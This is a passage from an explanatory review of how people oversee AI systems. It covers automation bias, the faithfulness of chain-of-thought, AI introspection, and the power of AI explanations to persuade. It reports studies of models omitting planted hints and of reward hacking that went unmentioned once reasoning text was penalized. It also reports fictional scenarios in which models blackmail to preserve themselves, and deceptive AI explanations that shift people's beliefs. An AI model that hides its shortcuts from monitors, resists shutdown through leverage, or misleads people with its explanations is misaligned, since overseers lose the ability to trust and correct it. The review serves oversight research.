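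Many of those measures have nothing to do with awareness. Tiredness, workload, time pressure and screen layout can affect how much people rely on a system. A hospital that gave its pharmacists more time for each prescription might reduce automation bias without teaching them anything. The provider can't arrange this because the hospital sets the workload, yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier think organizations using the systems should share the duty, since the Act already requires them to choose and support competent overseers.

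Laux and Ruschemeier also warn about overcorrection. Because the Act mentions only excessive reliance, a provider could protect itself by designing a system that encourages overseers to reject its output. This would do little harm to the provider, but it would hurt the organization using the system and the people whom a correct answer would have helped. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that lawmakers may have accepted this risk to keep decisions in human hands. Some people already trust algorithms less than humans even when the algorithms are more accurate, and a warning about automation bias would add to their distrust.

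Enforcing the duty would be hard too. A court can't observe awareness directly, and it can rarely tell from a single bad decision whether automation bias was the cause. People also disagree about the right outcome for many decisions, such as whom to interview for a job. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might look at time stamps to see whether overseers had paid attention.

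They suggest that it might be best to test each oversight arrangement experimentally, but they doubt that regulators would want to impose the expense on every high-risk system. Such a test would have to include correct outputs as well as planted errors, or people could score well just by distrusting every output.

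## Whether AI self-reports fail the way human ones do

Lessons about how people misreport their reasons can help overseers judge AI explanations only if those explanations go wrong in similar ways. In experiments, the failures look alike. Like the shoppers choosing stockings, models often leave out whatever tipped their choice. They can also report fairly well how much weight they give to factors researchers ask about, as the people choosing homes could. The causes are less alike, and training can make a model's explanations worse in a way that the human studies give no reason to expect.

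### Planting a hint

To test whether reasoning text is faithful, researchers often plant a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B. Then they ask the same question in a new conversation, with an added line suggesting that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, because nothing else changed. The model's score is the share of these switches for which its reasoning text acknowledges the hint. Researchers leave out questions on which the answer stayed the same, since the hint may have had no effect.

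The method goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the right one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B even when it was wrong, and their accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong answer and no mention of the ordering. This closely resembles the stocking study, in which position also swayed the choice.

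Newer models acknowledge hints more often, but the rates vary widely. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in prompts. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds on 12 open-weight models. Across the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the acknowledgement rate varied by model from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did, so an overseer can't assume that a bigger model explains itself more faithfully.

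What an overseer learns also depends on which text they read. By a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of the replies that followed. Young takes this to mean that models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. But a reply also summarizes the reasoning, and may omit the hint along with most of the working. In either case, someone who reads only the reply will usually not learn about the hint.

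Models mention some influences less often than others. In Young's tests, they acknowledged suggestions from the user 53.9% of the time, one of the lowest rates for any type of hint. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. These results are more reassuring than the average of the two rates would be, because an overseer mostly needs to know about the harmful hints.

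All these percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young used three automated methods to judge the same cases and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A text that omits the hint may still correctly describe other influences on the answer.

Researchers can occasionally confirm the result by looking inside the model. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. When they analyzed its internal workings, they found what would be motivated reasoning in a person: the model had started from the 4 and worked backward to an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead there.

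### What models can report when asked

Hint tests show whether a model mentions an influence without being asked, but a model that doesn't might still be able to report it when asked. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models directly about such influences. Their method resembles the one Morris and colleagues used with people choosing homes, and Adam Morris worked on both studies.

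The researchers first gave the models preferences that couldn't be guessed from what buyers usually like. They made up 100 characters, who each chose between options of one kind. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Each character chose whichever option had the higher weighted total. The models trained on 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights.

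The models had learned the preferences well. In new choices, the weights they used correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see those choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

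| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models that had learned the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same models after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the models already had, before that training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences the models already had, after it | 0.71 | 0.70 |

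The first row shows that the models weren't just guessing what a typical buyer would want. The last two rows show that training the models to report their preferences also helped with preferences the researchers hadn't instilled, such as which cereal the model thought Jean Valjean would choose. After training, the models were nearly as accurate as people are when they report their preferences about homes.

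These results and the hint tests together look much like the human pattern. Models did fairly well when asked for the weights of named attributes, but badly at volunteering an influence. The comparison is loose, because the two kinds of test used different models and Plunkett and colleagues didn't plant hidden influences.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, came closer to Nisbett and Wilson's own standard that a report shows self-knowledge only if it beats an outsider's prediction. They asked models to predict their own output without first working it out. One task was to name a particular word in the reply they were about to give, and another was to predict which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Even Qwen3-235B, which was the worst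 at predicting itself, did better than the other models trying to predict it. But a model could predict its choice correctly and still be wrong about the reason for it.

### Whether accurate reports come from introspection

A model can report its preferences accurately without introspection. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to choose low ceilings may also have directly taught it to say that it wants low ceilings.

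Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found simpler explanations for other results that researchers had taken as signs of introspection. These results concern a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In one kind of test, researchers sort sentences into two groups by the activations they produce, show the model some sentences with their group labels, and ask it to label new ones. A model that succeeds seems to be reading its own activations.

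Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that had access only to the input, and these did as well as the models or better. In a related test, the labels recorded how strongly a model kept to a fact it had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt gave the capital as Rome. Llama 3-70B chose the right label out of three 46% of the time, while a classifier given only the two names (here, "France" and "Rome") was right 50% of the time. When the researchers returned to the first test and made the labels arbitrary, so that a sentence's meaning gave no clue to its label, the models did hardly better than they would have by always choosing the more common label.

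Nisbett and Bellows similarly found in 1977 that people who hadn't seen a job applicant's file guessed the influences on a judgment as accurately as the women who had read it. But the objection doesn't apply to Plunkett's experiment, because nobody could work out random weights from the question. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's strong controls, and note only that the models may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves instead of monitoring their decisions as they made them.

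Singh and colleagues also reexamined an experiment in which Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Claude models. The models could sometimes detect the change. Singh's team included a new condition in which they used only the prompt to push the model toward the concept and left the activations unaltered. The four open-weight models they tested often reported tampering in this condition too, even when the instructions explained the difference. They seem to have detected something unusual without identifying what it was. The Claude models might do better, but researchers outside Anthropic can't run this test on them.

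When an overseer relies on unchecked reports, it matters whether an accurate report counts as introspection, because a model that bases its reports on the wording of its input will be wrong whenever that wording is misleading.

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested this with four leading models from late 2025. The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason, so none of the 200 runs succeeded. With each action, they also rated their own distress from 1 to 7. One tool did nothing for the task but was described as clearing "processing strain" and returning the system to a neutral state. After using it, the models rated their distress 1.17 points lower on average. A tool that only checked the system's status had much less effect. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5's self-report went from "frustrated" (5) to "cautiously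 optimistic" (3).

The tool's description was enough to produce the drop, even when the tool returned a neutral message. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite an instruction to treat such language as cosmetic and report only on the task. The ratings may have tracked some internal state that the description changed, much as a sugar pill can make a patient feel better, and Szeider doesn't conclude that they were false. But an overseer still couldn't have used them to tell whether the task was going well.

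### Translating a model's activity into text

If a model's own account is unreliable, an overseer might prefer a tool that reads its activations. Anthropic researchers presented one in 2026, the natural language autoencoder. One adapted copy of the model describes an activation in English. Another copy uses only that description to try to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for closer reconstructions. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

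Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a close reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. In their example, an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation. The reconstruction could then be just as close even if the claim about bad news were false, as long as the wording of that claim didn't distort it. They compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to find him but doesn't know what he did on the night in question.

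Anthropic's measurements give some support to their philosophical argument. The researchers removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions. Removing true claims hurt the reconstruction most, but removing false claims close to the topic also hurt it. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

A better way to test what an activation does is to change it. Lindsey and colleagues asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found activity that seemed to represent Texas before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the pattern did, the answer would probably not have changed this way.

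Anthropic's researchers know about the problem, so they advise treating the descriptions as hypotheses, and they checked their main findings by other methods. In one check, a description suggested that the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, converted the edit back into activations, and got the model to end the line with "mouse" about half the time.

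Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest for the behavior people most want to catch, such as hidden goals, because nobody knows the right answer. The tool has done well when the answer is known. For example, an automated auditor using it found the cause of a flaw that researchers had planted in a model, without seeing the training data. This supports using the tool to find leads, but it doesn't show how often the tool's descriptions of an ordinary model's goals are true.

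### Three causes of a false self-report

A model may describe itself falsely because it has no access to the process it is describing, because it imitates how people explain themselves, or because training favored some statements over others.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku likely lacked access to how it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. It probably imitated human explanations because it lacked access to its own method. Nisbett and Wilson explained human confabulation in much the same way.

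Imitation of human self-reports is easier to recognize when a model describes something only a person could have done. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. In the last of six steps, the model said it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no way of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think it was mimicking the many human accounts of creative work in its training text.

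Comșa and Shanahan contrast this with a report that did depend on how the model was working. An older Gemini model correctly reported that its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, was low, inferring this from how consistent its recent responses had been. They count this as a minimal form of introspection because the setting helped to cause the report. It would not count under a stricter definition, because anyone who read the same responses could have drawn the same conclusion.

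Pressure from training is the most worrying cause for people overseeing AI, because it can make explanations less informative than they used to be. During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning text.

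Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any model Google released. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning text, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the real number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, about 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. An overseer who judged the problem by how often the reasoning text discussed shortcuts would have thought it had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter.

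The report also describes a comparable run without this pressure (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). In that run, the model's talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Training can also put less direct pressure on a model's reasoning text. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on openly available models. Some of the training included a common penalty for output that differs from what the model would have written before training. With this penalty, the models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning text described solving the problem properly. Presumably the penalty preserved the old way of writing while the reward changed what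 the models did.

These causes call for different remedies. Practice at accurate reporting, like the training Plunkett and colleagues gave, might help a model that would otherwise imitate people. But a later penalty on what the model writes could still distort its reports. Overseers can't detect such a penalty by reading the explanation, so they would have to ask the developer whether it ever graded the reasoning text during training.

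### Which lessons carry over

The main lesson of the choice blindness experiments is that a false explanation can sound just like a true one, and this applies almost unchanged to models. A model's fluency and confidence are weak evidence that its explanation is true. Detail may even be a bad sign, since Yanda Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning text tended to be longer than faithful text. Specialists overlook this too. Barez and colleagues used an automated count and found that 217 of 1,000 recent papers involving chain of thought relied on it as an account of how the model reached its answer, including 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

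AI self-reports can also be checked the way human ones are, by comparing them with behavior. In the choice blindness experiments, researchers compared a person's report with the photograph the person had picked, and in a hint test they compare the model's report with the answer it gave without the hint.

The distinction between thinking aloud and explaining may partly apply to AI. Šekrst and Geld recall that the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon trusted people's reports of what was already on their minds during a task more than their inferences about why they had done something. Young's results fit this, since models acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning text than in the reply that followed. But Google's training run shows that reasoning text can stop reflecting what a model does, so overseers shouldn't treat it as thinking aloud.

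Advice about embarrassment is less useful with models. An interviewer can put an embarrassed shopper at ease, but when a model doesn't mention a hint, its training is a more likely reason than embarrassment. Szeider's experiment also suggests that soothing language can change a model's report without making it more informative.

Human memory is also a poor guide to how AI self-reports fail. It is best to question people soon after a choice, before their memory fades, but a model that continues the same conversation can still draw on the earlier text an hour later. If the model never had access to the process that produced that text, asking sooner won't help.

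The largest difference is that people share a background. Someone who hears that a friend rejected a home because of the traffic can imagine doing the same, and will often be right about the friend. Few people would guess from their own experience that a model adds 36 and 59 with the help of a lookup table. The model's explanation about carrying the one seems convincing because readers would have added the numbers that way, but that isn't evidence that the model did.

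### Running the model again

Overseers of AI can run a test that psychologists can't. The 1977 studies couldn't show what had influenced a particular shopper, because researchers couldn't erase her memory and have her choose again with the stockings rearranged. Overseers can do almost exactly this with a model by rerunning it, with no memory of the first run, on the same prompt with one detail changed.

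Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI system whether two drugs are safe to take together and mentions that a senior doctor has approved the combination. The system replies that it is safe and explains how the liver handles the two drugs. The pharmacist can ask again in a new conversation without mentioning the doctor. If the system now advises against the combination, the doctor's approval probably influenced the first answer, even though the explanation was only about the liver.

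One rerun isn't enough if the system's answers vary by chance. Young reduced this problem by setting the temperature to zero, but users of a commercial product often can't. The pharmacist could instead ask the question ten times mentioning the doctor's approval and ten times leaving it out. If the system approved the combination nine times with the mention and three times without it, chance would be an unlikely explanation. She should also try removing a different remark of about the same length, in case any small change to the question shifts the answer.

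This takes time, and it works better for advice than for actions. An overseer can't rerun an order that an AI system has already sent to a supplier, but may be able to repeat the decision in a simulation.

Reruns also reveal only the influences that the overseer thinks to change. Knowledge of human psychology could directly help the overseer choose them. Someone who remembers the stocking study might reorder the options, and someone who knows how readily people defer to experts might leave out the doctor. But psychology would probably not prompt anyone to look for an answer hidden in the question's metadata, another of the hints Young planted.

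## People asked to trace an AI's written reasoning

Researchers can also rerun a model to learn how the sentences in its reasoning text depend on each other. They delete a sentence, let the model continue without it, and see what it writes instead. In a 2025 experiment, people who had only the text did little better than chance at predicting which deletions would make a difference, partly because the test measured something narrower than it seems to.

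Levy and colleagues, three of whom ran the experiment, cite it as evidence that readers can't identify causal relations in an AI's written reasoning.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

The researchers used reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for 15 grade-school math problems. They chose easy problems so that readers could concentrate on the reasoning rather than the math. They split each text into sentences and picked a target sentence from the first 20. Then they removed one earlier sentence, left the others in place, and had the model write the target sentence again. An AI model rated from 1 to 10 how similar the new sentence was to the old one in meaning and in its role in the solution. If the two were different enough, the researchers counted the target as depending on the removed sentence.

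The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' output and used the same hardware throughout, so that only the deletion could have changed the target.

Each question showed a math problem and the model's reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked A to D. Readers had to say which one of the four the target depended on. As a hint, they saw the start of the new sentence the model wrote when that earlier sentence was missing.

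In one question, DeepSeek-R1 is working out how many of 20 dance students take each class. After finding that 4 take contemporary dance and that a quarter of the remaining 16 take jazz, it writes the target sentence, "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." The target depended on "Let me calculate 25% of 16", which readers also chose most often. Without that sentence, the model began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25" instead. The target did not depend on the sentence that first gives the number 16, presumably because a later sentence repeated the number.

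### Barely better than guessing

Eighty people, nearly all with a bachelor's or master's degree, answered 50 questions each. They averaged 29% correct, where guessing would have given 25%, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. The average corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.15, compared with about 0.43 for people deciding whether to switch to an AI's answer in the data that Berger and colleagues pooled.

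On 25 of the questions, at least half of the readers chose the same answer, which would almost never happen by guessing. That answer was right on 10 of the 25, or 40%. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which doesn't match any whole number out of 25.) The figure was still 40% when the researchers included questions on which as few as 30% of readers agreed. Agreement between two overseers is therefore weak evidence that they have read a text correctly.

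Background made no detectable difference to accuracy. People who had studied science or technology averaged 28% and others 30%. The 68 who already knew about reasoning text averaged 29%, and the 12 who didn't averaged 30%. Frequent users of AI did no better than occasional ones, and people who had expected to do well did no better than those who hadn't. Readers took 52 seconds per question on average, but those who took longer were no more accurate.

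The researchers conclude that even exceptional ability would not help, which is a stronger claim than their data support. If every reader had had the same 29% chance on every question, luck alone would have given the scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with the actual 8.6. More than half of the variation was therefore probably luck, which would make a modest benefit from education hard to detect. Also, readers who had seen reasoning text before were not necessarily experts on how models use it.

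The only large difference was between the models. Readers got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's. With 80 readers, 20.9% is too far below the 25% expected from guessing to be bad luck, so readers must have been following some rule that led them away from the right answer. But there were only about 25 questions for each model, so the gap may be due more to the particular questions than to the models.

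### What readers chose instead

The questions that most readers got wrong suggest what the rule was.

| Target sentence | Readers' most common choice | Sentence it depended on | What the model wrote without that sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, 100% increase is doubling." | An example saying that a 100% increase would double the value | The repairs raised the house's value by 150% | "Wait, 150% of the original value..." |
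| If Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times 20 | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle | "Seattle has 20 sheep." | A remark about using Charleston's sheep to find Toulouse's |
| Does Carla lose her progress when the download restarts? | The restatement of the problem, which mentions the restart | "First, let me break down the problem into parts." | "Let me break it down step by step." |
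| "Wait, is that right?" | 60% of $5 is $3 | "Okay, let's see." | "Therefore, the total cost should be..." |

In each case, readers chose a sentence that supplies something the target is about. This would be a sensible way to read a person's argument, because people normally mention a fact when the next step needs it. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own choices in much the same way, by asking what would plausibly have caused them.

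The table also shows how little a deletion can change. In the download problem, the model replaced the missing sentence with one that means almost the same. It may well have asked about Carla's progress a few lines later, but the comparison covered only the next sentence. In the problem about the price of glasses, the model had already reached the right total, $64, before the target sentence. "Okay, let's see" affected whether the model stopped to check, but that doesn't make those words a reason for its answer.

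Turning off the randomness adds another difficulty, because the model then always writes the most likely next word, however narrow the margin. Suppose it was 51% likely to continue with "Wait" and 49% with "Therefore". A trivial edit could make "Therefore" more likely, and the result would look the same as if the edit had shifted the probabilities a lot.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single reasoning text is not enough to establish cause and effect, because the model could have written many others. They had the model continue from the same point 100 times and compared the outcomes with and without a given sentence. Models often bring back a removed idea, so the researchers also kept intervening until it no longer returned. Sentences inserted by hand tended to have small, unstable effects on a model's decisions, while replacements the model itself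 had written at that point had larger effects. Deleting a sentence may likewise leave a text the model would never have produced.

Remarks such as "let me break this down" can matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied the resampling method to ten hard math problems that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final answer more than calculations did. The model's choice of approach often determined the calculations that followed. So readers who skip the planning remarks and study the arithmetic may miss the sentences that affect the answer more, at least when the problem is hard.

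A model may hardly need its written reasoning on easy problems. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict a model's final answer from its activations. On exam questions that mostly require recall, the classifier could often tell what a version of DeepSeek-R1 would answer almost as soon as it began to reason. An AI that could read only the text couldn't tell until much later. Stopping the model once the classifier was confident cut up to 80% of the text on these questions, with similar accuracy, but only 30% on graduate-level science questions, where the answer emerged gradually in both the activations and the text. The grade-school problems in the tracing experiment are probably closer to the recall questions, so readers may have been looking for dependencies in text that the model largely didn't need.

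### Harder problems and better measures

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with new readers. The closest follow-up, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), used AI judges, a better measure of each step's importance, and some much harder problems. The researchers stopped a model's reasoning after each step, had it finish 50 times from there, and measured the share of runs that reached its original answer. They counted a step as important if it changed that share by more than 10 percentage points.

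The opening example is a competition geometry problem. One remark in the model's reasoning is about a possible mistake in setting up the problem, and a later one is about whether point A was placed wrongly. The two remarks read much the same, but the first made no difference, while the second raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

The judges read texts from a small model, in which fewer than 2% of steps were important. AI judges without special training found these steps more often than chance but fell far short of the best score possible given the measurements. Training helped, mainly when the model's final answer was wrong. In texts that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the steps that trained judges rated most important (the top 0.5%) were in fact important, compared with 8% to 16% in texts that ended in a right answer. Part of this gap may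 exist because the important step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

These results don't depend on a single deletion and a single continuation, so they answer some of the objections to the experiment with people. The measure is also different, since it picks out turning points in the reasoning rather than premises. Du and colleagues point out that a logically necessary step can count as unimportant if the model was certain to write it anyway.

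Another study, *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026), used a definition closer to deletion, calling a step important if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. A strong AI judge that read the whole text sorted steps into important and removable with at most 60% accuracy, where chance would give about 50%. Classifiers that used the model's activations reached 80% or more. The labeling method also relied on the model's internals, which may have favored the classifiers, although the researchers repeated the test with other labels as a control.

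The best additional evidence about human readers is indirect. In *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), pairs of researchers independently marked how the steps in 31 reasoning texts relate to each other, for example which premise leads to which result. They agreed almost perfectly (0.92 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). On competition math, the team then compared links of this kind, most of them marked by an AI, with how much the model's predictions for a later step changed when it was blocked from using an earlier one. This causal measure predicted the links no better than assuming that each step depends on the steps just before it. So people can agree on how the steps in a text relate, and those relations can still be a poor guide to which steps the model used.

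Ordinary reading still has some use. Lee and colleagues also looked at steps that a model went on to comment on. The steps were correct 78% of the time when the comment was approving, 66% when it was uncertain and 46% when it was negative. An overseer who takes "I'm not sure about this" as a reason to check the previous line is using a rule learned from people, and it works here. But the rule helps them judge whether a step is right, while participants in the tracing experiment had to identify which step led to which.

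### What knowing about confabulation would change

The experiment didn't measure what readers believed about human psychology or teach them any, so it can't show whether readers who know that people confabulate would do better. To raise scores, that knowledge would have to help readers pick the correct sentence out of four. Suspicion alone wouldn't help, because a reader who concluded that the whole text was a made-up story would still have to choose a sentence, and would get about 25% right. The format is therefore good for testing a lesson, since scores would rise only if readers got better at telling the correct sentence from the others.

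Macar and colleagues' study of fictional scenarios in which models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves, illustrates the difference between doubting a text and understanding it. The reasoning text contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In all four models, removing such statements hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail, though a reader relying on folk psychology would take them as the motive. Sentences in which the model worked out a plan had more effect.

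A reader who had studied confabulation might well have doubted the statement about survival, and would have been right to, but would have had equal reason to doubt the sentences about the plan. Someone had to run the model again to learn which of them mattered.

Levy and colleagues suspect a more basic problem, which is that a model's text may contain something like the private abbreviations in their whiteboard example. In another example, a program adds 10 to every number it writes down and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one. They leave open whether real models do anything like this, since training on ordinary language may push models toward using words with their ordinary meanings. The readers' low scores don't show that models use a private code, because repeated facts and near-ties between possible next words could also produce low scores.

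Readers might have avoided some of the mistakes in the table if they had known two fairly simple things. Deleting one copy of a fact that a text states twice often changes little, and the opening remarks can affect whether a model stops to check its work. But readers would have learned this from experiments on models. They also couldn't rely on their own sense of which texts are helpful. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found that people preferred reasoning laid out as a plan or broken into subproblems, although plainer step-by-step text was better for checking.

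## AI explanations that persuade whether or not the answer is right

People who can't trace how a model reached its answer might still use its explanation to judge whether the answer is right. Most experiments on this find that explanations make people accept more answers, including wrong ones. People reject wrong answers more often when they have evidence against the explanation, such as a counterargument, a source or a contradiction in the text. Knowing how people confabulate would lead an overseer to look for some of these cues but not others.

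### Five ways to present an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to hard math, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve most of the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

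All the answers came from DeepSeek-R1. One group of 25 saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the model's reasoning text, a summary of it, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. The d′ values in the last column below are calculated from the group averages.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
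|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning text raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The summaries made people slightly more likely to accept right answers and slightly less likely to accept wrong ones. Only the post-hoc explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers, and they raised acceptance of right ones by much more. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that reasoning text and post-hoc explanations made people accept answers whether or not they were right, but their figures don't support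 such a sharp contrast.

People told right answers from wrong ones almost equally well with the two-sided format and the reasoning text, but those who saw both sides accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong. That is an advantage if missing an error is worse than rejecting a right answer. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, and the researchers report no significance tests. Chance could easily have produced the 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted.

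The experiment also shows how badly people judge faithfulness. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the post-hoc explanations after the researchers gave it the answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct. It was explaining an answer it hadn't produced, much as people in the choice blindness experiments explain choices they didn't make. Yet people said that 83% of these explanations had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning text. When people found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, compared with 36% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly (56% compared with 67%).

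Larger experiments give firmer evidence that explanations persuade people without helping them judge whether the AI is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and made no detectable difference to accuracy, even though everyone found out after each decision whether they had been right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations made people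 follow the advice more often, by a similar amount whether or not it was right.

### The case against an answer

A two-sided explanation helps only if its objections are good. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the AI solves a calculus problem correctly, and the arguments against its answer are mostly that someone could have made a sign error or forgotten a factor of one half. Readers who can do the calculus will see that neither mistake occurred, but other readers now have a reason to doubt a correct answer. Seeing both sides may have misled even people who said they knew the answer immediately. They correctly judged 61.5% of answers after seeing both sides, compared with 80.0% after seeing the answer alone, though there were few such cases.

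An earlier fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found a similar drawback when people saw arguments for both answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a test of scalable oversight, also showed people both arguments. In the 2023 experiment, when the one-sided explanation was wrong, people who saw both sides judged claims significantly more accurately than people who saw only that explanation. But when the one-sided explanation was right, they judged 73% of claims correctly, compared with 87% for people who saw it alone. When it was wrong, they also did not do significantly better than people who had read passages retrieved by a search (56% against 54%). Each group had only 16 people.

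An overseer who knows about confabulation could well look for a counterargument. Just as participants in the choice blindness experiments could find reasons for liking either face, models can argue for whichever answer someone gives them. A pharmacist who remembered this could ask the AI system for the best case that the two drugs are unsafe together. If that case seemed just as good, she would know that the first explanation should not have reassured her, though she would still have to find out which case was true.

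### Reasons to believe a false headline

A wrong answer with a reason attached can mislead people more than a wrong answer alone. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, people saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their rating. Some people saw only a label of "true" or "false". Others also saw a reason, which GPT-3, an early language model, had written by completing the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". Some of the feedback was honest. The rest had the wrong label and, where there was a reason, it supported that label.

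A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content made the deceptive explanations more persuasive. Another possible reason is that honest explanations often confirm what people already think, which leaves little room for their ratings to change.

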